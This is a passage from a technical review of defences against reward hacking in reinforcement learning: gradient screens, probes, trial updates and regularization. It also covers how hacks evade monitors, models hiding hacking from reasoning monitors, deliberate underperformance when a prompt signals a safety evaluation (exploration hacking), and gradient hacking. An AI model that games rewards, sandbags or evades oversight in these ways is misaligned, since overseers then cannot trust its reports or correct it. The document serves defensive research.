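| 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here. With 20 hacks, the screen classifies 89.8% of the rollouts correctly, but a screen that never flags anything would classify 98% correctly.

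The four remaining hacks could still do damage. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but first fine-tuning them on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which showed reward hacking, strongly changed how they behaved in later reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning was supervised imitation with a higher share of hacks, so the result doesn't show that 0.45% would be enough. But GRPO can give a rare successful hack a very large advantage, which supervised training doesn't do.

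In a simple model, hacking spreads at a rate proportional to the number of hacks that training reinforces. If it would double every 10 steps without a screen, it still doubles every 50 steps with a screen that always catches 80% of hacks. The delay helps if someone uses it to find and close the loophole.

The 80% figure is hard to establish. If a screen catches 16 of 20 known hacks, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If 2% of rollouts are hacks, an overseer would have to carefully inspect about 1,000 rollouts to find those 20.

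### Checks to run before trusting a screen

Nautiyal recommends controls for gradient size, fluency, headroom, parameter coverage, context and random variation. The other checks below follow from the retraining studies, the vector experiments in the previous section and the base-rate calculation. The checks near the top need no extra training.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Rank rollouts by gradient length alone | Scores that measure the size of an update and not what it teaches |
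| Rank them by average log-probability, then compare rollouts of equal fluency | Scores that detect typical or unusual text |
| Replace the reference with a random direction and with an unrelated but meaningful one | A reference with no specific connection to the behaviour |
| Calculate the best result that any method could get | A test that cannot tell good methods from bad ones |
| Confirm that the measured parameters include those the behaviour changes | A measurement that cannot detect the behaviour at all |
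| Build the reference from the behaviour as it occurs in the policy's own responses | A reference that points in an irrelevant or opposite direction |
| Sample several sets of responses from each model | A verdict that depends on one lucky sample |
| Report hacks caught and clean rollouts lost at a realistic base rate | A screen that works on a balanced test set but not on rare hacks |
| Plant a behaviour with a known cause | Faulty code or a weak method mistaken for a behaviour with no removable cause |
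| Retrain without the flagged rollouts, and without an equal number of random ones | Scores that pick out suspicious rollouts whose removal makes no difference |
| Remove similar rollouts as a group | Harm that seems to vanish because each rollout has near-duplicates |
| Test the retrained model on unrelated abilities | A behaviour that disappeared only because the model learned less of everything |
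| Collect new rollouts during retraining instead of replaying old ones | Effects that arise through the data the policy collects later |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | A result that holds for one model only |

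## Other ways to find out what an update would teach

A gradient screen that passed all these checks would still have to be worth the resources it takes. An overseer could instead compare the model's activations, train a trial copy to see what it learns, or restrict training without examining any update.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a text. They take less compute than gradients because they need no backward pass. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used them to trace a safety failure in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model.

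The failure appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of response pairs and makes the accepted response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time if the prompt added "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs as follows:

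1. Find 150 harmful prompts with a formatting instruction on which the model refused before DPO and sometimes complied afterwards.
2. Run the earlier model on both responses to each prompt, average one layer's activations over each response, and subtract the refusal's average from the compliant response's.
3. Average the 150 differences into a single vector, the probe.
4. For each training pair, subtract the rejected response's average activation from the accepted one's, and rank the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

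In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful compliance by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Dropping all pairs that involved four of the 20 models behind the dataset cut it by 84%.

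Ranking the data with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method adapted from LESS and $500 for a language model judge. The probe and gradient costs exclude the search for the 150 prompts that both methods used. That search took about 3.2 million sampled responses, and the judge did not need the prompts. The probe reduced the behaviour most when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better at the smallest filter size.

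Refusal may also be an unusually easy target. In Rosser and Lee's supervised filtering study, most behaviours survived the removal of the data that seemed responsible, and refusal was the one exception. This probe also came from a failure that training had already produced, so to screen an update in advance, an overseer would have to supply examples of the behaviour some other way.

### Cheap projections as approximate influence

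Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain why comparing activations might predict what training does. Let $v$ be a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, such as an "evil" persona. Let $u$ be the gradient of a training response's log-probability with respect to that layer's activations. If we ignore curvature, training on the response changes the concept's strength on a test prompt in proportion to

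$$v^\top M u, \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top,$$

where each $J$ contains the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters. The full method, Concept Influence, also corrects for curvature.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix leaves $v \cdot u$. They next replace $u$ with the difference between the activations $a$ on the training response $y$ and on the model's own response $\hat y$ to the same prompt. This gives the *projection difference*,

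$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, \hat y)\big].$$

Dropping the second term gives the *vector filter*, $v \cdot a(x, y)$, which doesn't require generating a response. The paper calls both methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence, although replacing $u$ with a difference in activations is more of a heuristic than a derivation.

For the weights of a single linear layer, $M$ is the identity multiplied by $a_{\text{in}} \cdot a'_{\text{in}}$, the input factor in the ghost dot product. Ignoring that factor hardly changes the ranking if all the training examples are about equally similar to the test prompts, but it could change the ranking a lot if the examples come from different domains.

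The experiments fit this explanation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, each half harmful, then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. Concept Influence worked best. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for bad medical advice. But on mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

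Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The two slowest times exclude the curvature estimate, so the full gap is larger. In a test on a real dataset of assistant conversations, a model fine-tuned on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest scored as well on following instructions as a model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

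All these results come from preference training or supervised fine-tuning on fixed data, not from online reinforcement learning, where the policy writes its own training data. The projection difference would need changing there, because the training response is already the model's own. For a GRPO group, an overseer could weight each response's projection by its advantage:

$$\sum_i A_i \; v \cdot a(x, y_i).$$

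The advantages add up to zero, so the weighted sum is positive when the rewarded responses express the concept more strongly than the unrewarded ones. In the earlier group of one cheat and seven honest failures, suppose the projection onto a cheating direction is 0.6 for the cheat and 0.1 for each failure. The weighted sum is then about 1.3, which suggests that the update would reinforce cheating. This check takes little compute, but neither study tested it.

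### Looking for behaviours nobody named

Probes and reference gradients cover only what somebody thought to measure. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They test which features differ most between the accepted and rejected responses in a preference dataset. These features suggest what DPO will strengthen or suppress.

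According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which describes the same work, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. The method found a cluster of fan fiction about characters whose gas kills the fish in a pond. The accepted responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Ai2 (2026), which created the dataset, points out that nobody had to define this behaviour first. It seems unlikely that anyone would have thought to write a reference gradient for it.

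DPO also taught the model to invent web links and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire's fixes only partly reversed these two behaviours. The company sells a platform built on this method and lists online training as future work.

Kowal and colleagues ran a small test of the same idea. They trained a hidden trigger into a 33-million-parameter model and looked for features that appeared only after that training. They then ranked the training data by its influence on those features. The ranking had an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for chance, even though the search used no knowledge of the trigger.

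### Probes during reinforcement learning

Some researchers use activations in online training to judge the rollout rather than the effect of its update. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a probe to recognise reasoning that a model writes for show. The method sets a flagged rollout's reward to zero before GRPO computes the advantages, then sets that rollout's advantage to zero. As with GRAFT, a lone flagged cheat therefore no longer makes the honest failures in its group less likely.

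How a probe is used in training strongly affects whether it works. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), subtracting a linear probe's score from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, but adding a probe penalty directly to the training loss failed in all three. By step 720, none of the probes used in the loss still flagged known hacks at their original thresholds.

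Like the chain-of-thought monitors described earlier, a probe of this kind can miss a rollout that looks honest but would teach a bad habit. But it can flag a hack even when the hack's gradient is perpendicular to the overseer's reference.

### Trial updates

The most direct way to learn what an experience would teach is to train a copy of the agent on it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this for agents that learn a value function from a buffer of stored transitions. A transition records one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Their method, MCVL, works as follows:

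1. Train a reward model and the value function on transitions that contain no hacks.
2. When a new transition arrives, compare its reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly match, store the transition.
3. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of updates, one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
4. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states and score them with frozen copies of the reward model and value function.
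5. Store the transition if including it does not lower the score. If it does, discard it and reset the environment.

The score of a run of $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n),$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, $Q$ is the value function's estimate of everything after step $n$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

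If the score is always within $\epsilon$ of a policy's true expected return, MCVL rejects every transition it checks that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. The margin is $2\epsilon$ because the two scores MCVL compares can be wrong in opposite directions.

The guarantee is weak unless the reward model is very accurate. With the paper's usual settings ($\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$), a reward model that is off by up to 0.05 per step can make $\epsilon$ as large as 0.79, even with a perfect value function. The guarantee then covers only losses above about 1.6, out of a maximum return of 20. It also applies to one transition at a time, so small losses could add up over many transitions. In practice, though, both scores share many of the same errors, which cancel when the scores are compared.

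Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In every task, its final performance was about as good as that of an agent trained on the true reward. They also tried removing the trial updates and training on a frozen copy of the reward model from step 1.

| Gridworld | Exploit | Frozen reward model without trial updates |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 but leads the agent to move the box the wrong way | Matched the true-reward agent |
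| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | Collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Hacked, but the comparison is unfair |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay more than diamonds | Matched the true-reward agent |

The Tomato Watering comparison is unfair because MCVL scored its policies with a model of the world that the bucket could not distort, and MCVL did not prevent the hack without that model. The frozen reward model also matched the true-reward agent on all three robots. So in five of the seven tasks, most of the protection came from clean data, and the trial updates mattered only where the reward model learned from that data was inaccurate.

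Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. A transition changed the value function first, and by the time the policy changed, the value function and reward model both favoured the hack. Gradient screens may have the same problem, since they also look only one step ahead. The problem should be smaller with a policy gradient, which changes the policy immediately, and with a reference that does not learn from the suspect data. But a hack that takes many updates to develop could escape both checks.

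They also found that discarding a suspect transition worked better than replacing its reward with a punishment. Punished transitions stayed in the buffer and stopped the trial copies from learning the hack, so later trials could not detect it. Swapping labels worked well on OLMo's fixed data, but an overseer who reversed the advantages of suspect rollouts might run into the same problem.

### Why trial updates are hard with large models

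MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robots, whose networks are tiny. Its usual trial lasts 5,000 updates. Even with trials of ten updates, testing each of 512 rollouts against a shared baseline would take 5,130 trial updates for every round of real training. PPO and GRPO would also need new rollouts during each trial, because they learn from the current policy's attempts.

Noise is as serious a problem as the compute required. Suppose training on one rollout lowers a model's success rate on trusted tasks from 50% to 49.9%. The overseer would need about two million independent answers from each copy for that difference to be twice its standard error. MCVL enlarges the effect by including the new transition in every training batch of the trial, and reduces noise by using the same random seeds for both copies.

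The method also needs clean data and an evaluator that does not already score the exploit highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent collects boosts instead of finishing the course. If the reward model has learned to reward boosts, MCVL will admit transitions that teach the agent to collect them. Resetting the environment is easy in a coding sandbox but may be impossible on a live website.

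Testing groups of rollouts would be more realistic than testing them one at a time. An overseer could use gradients to collect similar suspicious rollouts, then train one copy of the model with the group and one without it. The effect would be larger than for a single rollout. Near-duplicates would also be left out together, so the effect of removing one would no longer be masked by others that teach the same thing.

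### The KL penalty

Some controls limit what training can do without asking what it teaches. The KL penalty, mentioned earlier, subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 8% of the time, passes by cheating 2% of the time and fails the other 90%. With a reward of 1 for passing and $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy solves the task honestly 75% of the time and cheats 19% of the time. The penalty keeps honest solutions four times as common as cheating, but the model still cheats more than nine times as often as before.

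The penalty does harm if ordinary training would have reduced the share of hacks. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, when each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty kept the share of wrong answers among rewarded answers at its original level. Without the penalty, that share fell and accuracy was 98%, compared with 82% with the penalty.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge it could fool, and the model hacked the judge to a similar degree at every penalty weight tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. But Ackermann and colleagues found that a tuned penalty prevented most of the damage in one of their runs.

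### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the length of the policy gradient instead. If $J$ is the expected training reward, they maximise $J - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To avoid computing second derivatives, they take a second gradient a small distance $h$ along the first, and update the parameters in the direction

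$$g(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{h}\Big[g\big(\theta + h\,g(\theta)\big) - g(\theta)\Big].$$

The penalty favours flat maxima over sharp ones. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but noise keeps the parameters slightly away from the top. At a distance of 0.1, the gradient has length 0.1 on a peak with curvature 1 and length 10 on a peak with curvature 100. The penalty uses the square of this length, so it is 10,000 times larger on the sharper peak.

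The argument that flatness prevents hacking is that similar responses get similar rewards around a flat maximum. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the training reward must be an error. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because it contains extra brackets.

The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose discrete tokens. The true reward also may not be smooth in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer incorrect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not rule out flat maxima that are wrong.

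The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments. In the table, the chat column shows the win rate against reference responses, and the other columns show test accuracy.

| Training | Chat, reward model (3B) | Mathematics, rule-based reward (1.5B) | Mathematics, language model judge (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
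| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Computing the second gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer. With so little added time, gradient regularization is worth trying whether or not an overseer also screens updates.

It only delayed the collapse in the TDGA experiment described earlier, so it is not enough by itself. The planted loophole may have worked however the model phrased its answer, which would make it a broad, flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient grow longer as the model began to fool the judge, so its length could serve as an alarm that takes little compute. But the alarm would miss exploits that sit at flat maxima, and it would not identify the rollouts responsible.

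### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Can it catch a behaviour nobody named? | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filtering | A trusted objective | About 8% to 65% more compute | Only if it conflicts with the reference | Online reinforcement learning, mostly for performance |
| Probe ranking | Examples of the behaviour | $30 for 378,000 pairs, plus finding the examples | Not with a single probe | DPO on a 7B model |
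| Concept Influence | A concept direction and test prompts | About 1.2 seconds per example, plus a curvature estimate | Only in a toy test | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Projection difference or vector filter | A concept direction | 0.14 or 0.06 seconds per example | No | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Sparse autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder and preference pairs | Running the model over the dataset | Yes, though it may not be able to remove it | DPO on models up to 70B |
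| Probe score in the reward | A probe for the behaviour | Reading activations for each rollout | No | Online reinforcement learning |
| MCVL | Clean data, a simulator and resets | 1.8 to 4.2 times the training time on robots | Yes, if it lowers the estimated return | Gridworlds and simulated robots |
| KL penalty | The original model | Running the original model on each rollout | May limit it, but does not identify it | Online reinforcement learning, with mixed results |
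| Gradient regularization | A tuned penalty strength | About 1% more time per step | May prevent it if the exploit is sharp, but does not identify it | Online reinforcement learning on models up to 3B |

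## How harmful updates could pass the screen

Only rollouts that pass the screen affect the next version of the policy, so over hundreds of steps, the kinds of harmful rollout the screen consistently misses can matter more than its average accuracy.

### Evasion that nobody intends

Selection alone can favour the hacks that a screen misses, even if the model has no information about the screen. Deliberate evasion requires much more. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), to resist reinforcement learning on purpose, a model would have to recognise that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, find a strategy that works, act on it, and keep doing so while training pushes the other way.

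*3 levels of threat obfuscation*, an essay on why misalignment may be hard to measure, describes several cases in which a model has a goal. According to the essay, ordinary training very likely produces models that aim for high reward and avoid misbehaviour only where someone would catch it; a model that hides a longer-term goal is less likely, and one that actively protects such a goal from training is less likely still. Selection can favour hacks that pass the screen even if the model has none of these goals, as long as the screen misses some hacks more often than others.

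Suppose a share $p_h$ of rollouts use hack $h$, all with the same positive advantage $A_h$, and the screen drops a random fraction $c_h$ of them. As in the earlier analysis of filtering with the training reward, their average log-probability gradient is $\nabla p_h / p_h$. After screening, the hack contributes

$$p_h\,(1 - c_h)\, A_h\, \frac{\nabla p_h}{p_h} = (1 - c_h)\, A_h\, \nabla p_h$$

to the expected update. This is what training without a screen would do if the hack's advantage were multiplied by its chance of passing. If two hacks are equally common and equally rewarded, and the screen catches one 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.8. The surviving rollouts reinforce the second hack eight times as much.

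The difference compounds. In the simple growth model from earlier, a hack that would double every 10 steps without a screen doubles every 100 steps at a 90% catch rate and every 12.5 steps at a 20% catch rate.

| | At the start | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the 90% hack | 1% | 1.4% |
| Rollouts with the 20% hack | 1% | 16% |
| Share of all hacks that the screen catches | 55% | 26% |

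The screen is unchanged, but its overall catch rate has halved. Flagged hacks have risen from 1.1% to 4.5% of rollouts, and hacks that pass from 0.9% to 12.9%. An overseer who inspects only flagged rollouts would badly underestimate how common hacks are.

Wong and colleagues found a gap of this kind in an environment where a model could earn reward by inventing facts in biographies. Their probe detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Selection may not be the only reason for the gap. The probe was trained on data from other tasks, so it may have been worse at detecting these hacks from the start.

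Another of their experiments fits the formula more closely. They simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels, so $c_h$ was the same for every kind of hack and, under the formula, no variant should gain on the others. In a coding environment, simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. An overseer should therefore also inspect rollouts that pass, and estimate the catch rate separately for each kind of hack.

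### Dropping a rollout or penalising it

An overseer who finds a hack could lower its reward instead of dropping it. For example, a GRPO group might contain two successful hacks and six honest failures, and the monitor might catch only one of the hacks. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Treatment | Caught hack | Missed hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the caught hack before computing advantages | No update | 2.45 | −0.41 |
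| Give the caught hack a reward of −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

With the penalty, the group's update is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{missed}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{caught}} \mid x).$$

Whatever the two hacks share, including the cheating, largely cancels out, leaving the difference between a hack the monitor misses and one it catches. This difference has the same form as the contrast-pair reference, but it points from detected cheating to undetected cheating.

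Dropping the caught hack neither reinforces nor discourages it. But the missed hack still gets a large advantage, and the honest failures become less likely. If the monitor had caught both hacks, the penalty would have been clearly better than dropping them, because each hack would have had an advantage of −1.73 and each failure 0.58. With both hacks dropped, the group would have had no effect on the policy.

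In their coding environment, Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged rollouts with dropping them. When they penalised rollouts flagged by a probe or a language model judge, the policy still learned to hack in most runs. With the probe, the policy first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal representations shifted, and the probe gave hacks lower scores than it would have given the same text in the original model. Dropping flagged rollouts prevented this shift completely, but the policy still learned the hacks that the probe had always missed. With judges, dropping brought no benefit.

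Even dropping rollouts according to the true labels failed in four of ten runs, possibly because dropping a hack never makes it less likely, so what the policy learns from other rollouts can still make it more common. Under a penalty that grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

Similar evidence comes from a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its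 solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, unrelated to any production model. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run whose penalty could not depend on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run. Anyone judging the training by what the model wrote would have thought hacking was declining.

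Penalties don't always teach evasion. In *Countdown-Code*, a flat penalty for detected hacks kept hacking below 20% and let performance on the real task keep improving. It also reduced hacking on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. *hacktrace* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with GRPO in which a probe penalty nearly eliminated hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, the probes used to lower the reward during training still flagged nearly all of 278 known hacks afterward, with few false alarms.

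The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier study by OpenAI, found that a penalty based on a model's written reasoning improved behaviour as long as training did not optimise against it too hard. Another possible explanation, from the group of eight, is that a penalty works if the monitor misses few hacks and its misses have no pattern. A gradient screen is unlikely to meet that standard currently, so dropping is the safer default. All this evidence comes from monitors that read text or activations, and a policy may adapt to a gradient screen more slowly or differently.

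### Harm perpendicular to every reference

A screen based on references measures only the part of an update that lies in the span of the references. Let $h$ be the gradient of some harmful behaviour. A step of size $\eta$ along an update $g$ increases that behaviour by about $\eta\, g \cdot h$. If $h$ is perpendicular to every reference, this increase can be large even when every score is zero, and projecting out conflicts with the references does not change it.

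This condition is easy to satisfy when a model has many parameters. If a model has a million trainable parameters and the overseer uses 100 references, only 0.01% of a random direction's squared length lies in their span, on average. Real behaviours are not random directions, however, because a model reuses the same features for many purposes. A reference for honesty in one setting may well conflict with dishonesty in another, but an overseer has to test this for each kind of harm.

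The obvious defence is to use several references for different behaviours and to record the length of the perpendicular component, which made up most of the long rollout in the earlier worked example. But more references mean more false alarms. If each of 20 references wrongly flags 5% of clean rollouts, and their errors are independent, together they flag 64%. Requiring a stronger conflict before each reference flags a rollout reduces the false alarms but lets weak conflicts through.

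### A few harmful tokens in a long rollout

A rollout's score is a sum over its tokens, so a long stretch of good work can outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose ten of an agent's 2,000 tokens contribute −1 each to the score, and the other 1,990 contribute 0.01 each on average. The total is 19.9 − 10 = 9.9, so a sign test keeps the rollout. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so training reinforces the ten harmful tokens as strongly as the rest.

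Lowering the threshold would not reliably solve this. If each token's contribution also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise over the whole rollout is about 13, which is larger in magnitude than the harmful passage's contribution of −10. In a window containing just those ten tokens, the noise is only about 1, so the passage stands out.

Scoring short spans is therefore a natural defence, and it would let the overseer remove a passage's gradient while keeping the rest of the rollout. But a buffer of 512 such rollouts contains over 100,000 windows of ten tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms per round. The evidence that token gradients can identify a behaviour comes from one planted word, and it depended on a reference from a similar context.

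Scoring spans can also miss harms that don't show up in any one short passage, such as flattery or a series of commands that is harmful only in combination. An overseer should score both the spans and the whole rollout, and inspect rollouts where the two scores conflict.

### Small changes that add up

Because measurements are noisy, an overseer usually has to tolerate slightly negative scores, so training can lower the trusted objective a little at every step. Suppose each step reduces the success rate on trusted tasks by 0.05 percentage points, and the overseer measures each change with a standard error of 0.5 points. Each drop is a tenth of the standard error, so the overseer can't distinguish it from noise. After 1,000 steps, the success rate would have fallen by 50 points.

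Adding up the measurements from each step helps little. If their errors are independent, the total after $N$ steps has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{N}$ points, while the drop is $0.05N$ points. The drop reaches three standard errors only after 900 steps, when the model has lost 45 points. If the overseer instead compares the current model directly with a saved copy from the start, the standard error stays at 0.5 points, and the drop reaches three standard errors after 30 steps, when the model has lost 1.5 points.

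The saved copy has to stay fixed, because if the overseer replaces it every ten steps, each comparison shows a drop of only half a point, about as large as the error. The overseer can also take the dot product of the total parameter change with the original references. This is quick to compute, but it is a first-order estimate, so it becomes less reliable the further the model has moved.

Cumulative checks of this kind show that something went wrong, but not which rollouts caused it. Restoring the saved copy undoes the damage and also removes everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

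### Behaviour the policy never samples

Methods that screen rollouts can catch a behaviour only if it appears in a rollout. One of Wong and colleagues' longer training runs has 400 steps of 256 rollouts, or 102,400 in total. A behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts would have about a 10% chance of appearing in that run, but would appear about ten times in ten million conversations after release. A behaviour that depends on a situation missing from the training prompts may never appear during training.

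If the policy never produces a harmful behaviour during training, there is no policy gradient term for the overseer to inspect, and training cannot directly discourage the behaviour. Updates from other rollouts can still strengthen it through shared parameters. An overseer who can write an example of the behaviour can detect this by using the example's gradient as a reference, since computing that gradient doesn't require the policy to produce the text.

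The missing behaviour can also be a good one. Jang and colleagues call it *exploration hacking* when a model strategically changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Under their formal definition, the policy almost never produces the behaviour developers want to reinforce but has a hidden ability to do so, which might show up on a slightly different prompt or after a small change to its parameters. A GRPO group of identical attempts teaches the model nothing, like the unanimous groups described earlier.

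Exploration hacking doesn't always lower the reward. A model could earn high reward in a way it prefers while avoiding the behaviour that developers intended to teach. Whether or not the reward drops, a gradient screen might miss the hacking, because each gradient accurately reflects what its rollout would teach and the problem is which rollouts the policy produced.

To study exploration hacking, Jang and colleagues deliberately trained models to underperform. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model passed about 65% of coding tests normally but only about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not recover the suppressed ability, although the model performed normally on other prompts throughout. In the same study, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their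 training. The models could form such plans but rarely acted on them, which was the main obstacle to exploration hacking.

The defences worked well on these models. A separate language model could distinguish deliberate underperformance from real inability by reading only the final outputs. Adding small random changes to the parameters sometimes improved performance on the suppressed tasks, which is a warning sign because noise normally makes a model worse. Supervised training on good examples, which bypasses exploration, restored the coding ability in about 100 steps and raised accuracy on a biology task from 80% to 98% in ten steps.

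Jang and colleagues caution that their models were fairly easy to catch, because the models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow training. Supervised training also requires good examples, which may not exist for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

The main defence against harmful behaviour that never appears in training is a set of behavioural tests on situations the training prompts do not cover. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, an overseer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1% in situations like those tested. That could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in ten million conversations. The bound does not apply to situations unlike the tests or to a model that can tell when it is being tested.

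### Gradient hacking

A model could also, in principle, try to influence the gradients. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a model that has its own goal, only pretends to share the training objective, and deliberately acts so that gradient descent updates it in a particular direction. For example, it might perform very badly whenever training began to change its goal, making such changes look harmful to performance. Hubinger worried that a model could use this to remove signs of deception before an inspection at the end of training. The proposed remedy is to inspect the model throughout training, which requires tools efficient enough to use that often.

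Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, defines gradient hacking more broadly, as a model influencing its own training, even if only for a while, by using knowledge about how training might unfold that the training algorithm does not use. Ngo later renamed this *credit hacking*, with exploration hacking and gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense as two kinds of it.

There is a strong case that gradient hacking is very hard when the training data is fixed. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, including those that carry out the manipulation. If those parameters increase the loss, gradient descent weakens them.

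Gradient descent also responds only to the slope at the model's current parameters, so a model can't prevent an update by arranging to fail if its parameters move too far. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for every unit that some parameter moves, but after 5 units the model fails and the loss jumps by 100. The slope at the start is −1 whether or not the jump exists. Training therefore moves the parameter toward the jump, and if it crosses the jump, later steps can remove whatever caused the failure. A commenter on Hubinger's essay similarly objected that a model has to tolerate some change to its goal before it fails, and that the gradient keeps pushing it toward that point.

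Published attempts to build a gradient hacker have so far failed. One commenter tried to train a digit classifier to make a deliberate mistake that later training could not correct, but ordinary fine-tuning corrected it. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These efforts were informal, and real training differs from the ideal case. Conjecture notes that clipping large gradients and averaging over batches could leave some room for manipulation, though developers could detect most of it by monitoring training.

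Reinforcement learning weakens the case because the policy produces its own training data, a situation Conjecture explicitly excludes from its argument. If a policy avoids an action, it isn't reinforced for that action until random exploration finds it, however high the reward would have been. The policy doesn't need to manipulate the loss or be protected from gradient descent for this to happen. Ngo also thinks that simple algorithms are easier to influence than those with a learned value function, because they are less accurate at attributing reward to the action that earned it. GRPO is simple in this sense, since it has no learned value function.

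Gradient hacking would have to distort the gradients, but exploration hacking leaves them accurate, so better gradient measurements would not solve it. An overseer could test for exploration hacking more directly by comparing what the policy tries with what it can do after supervised training on good examples.

### Keeping the defences out of training

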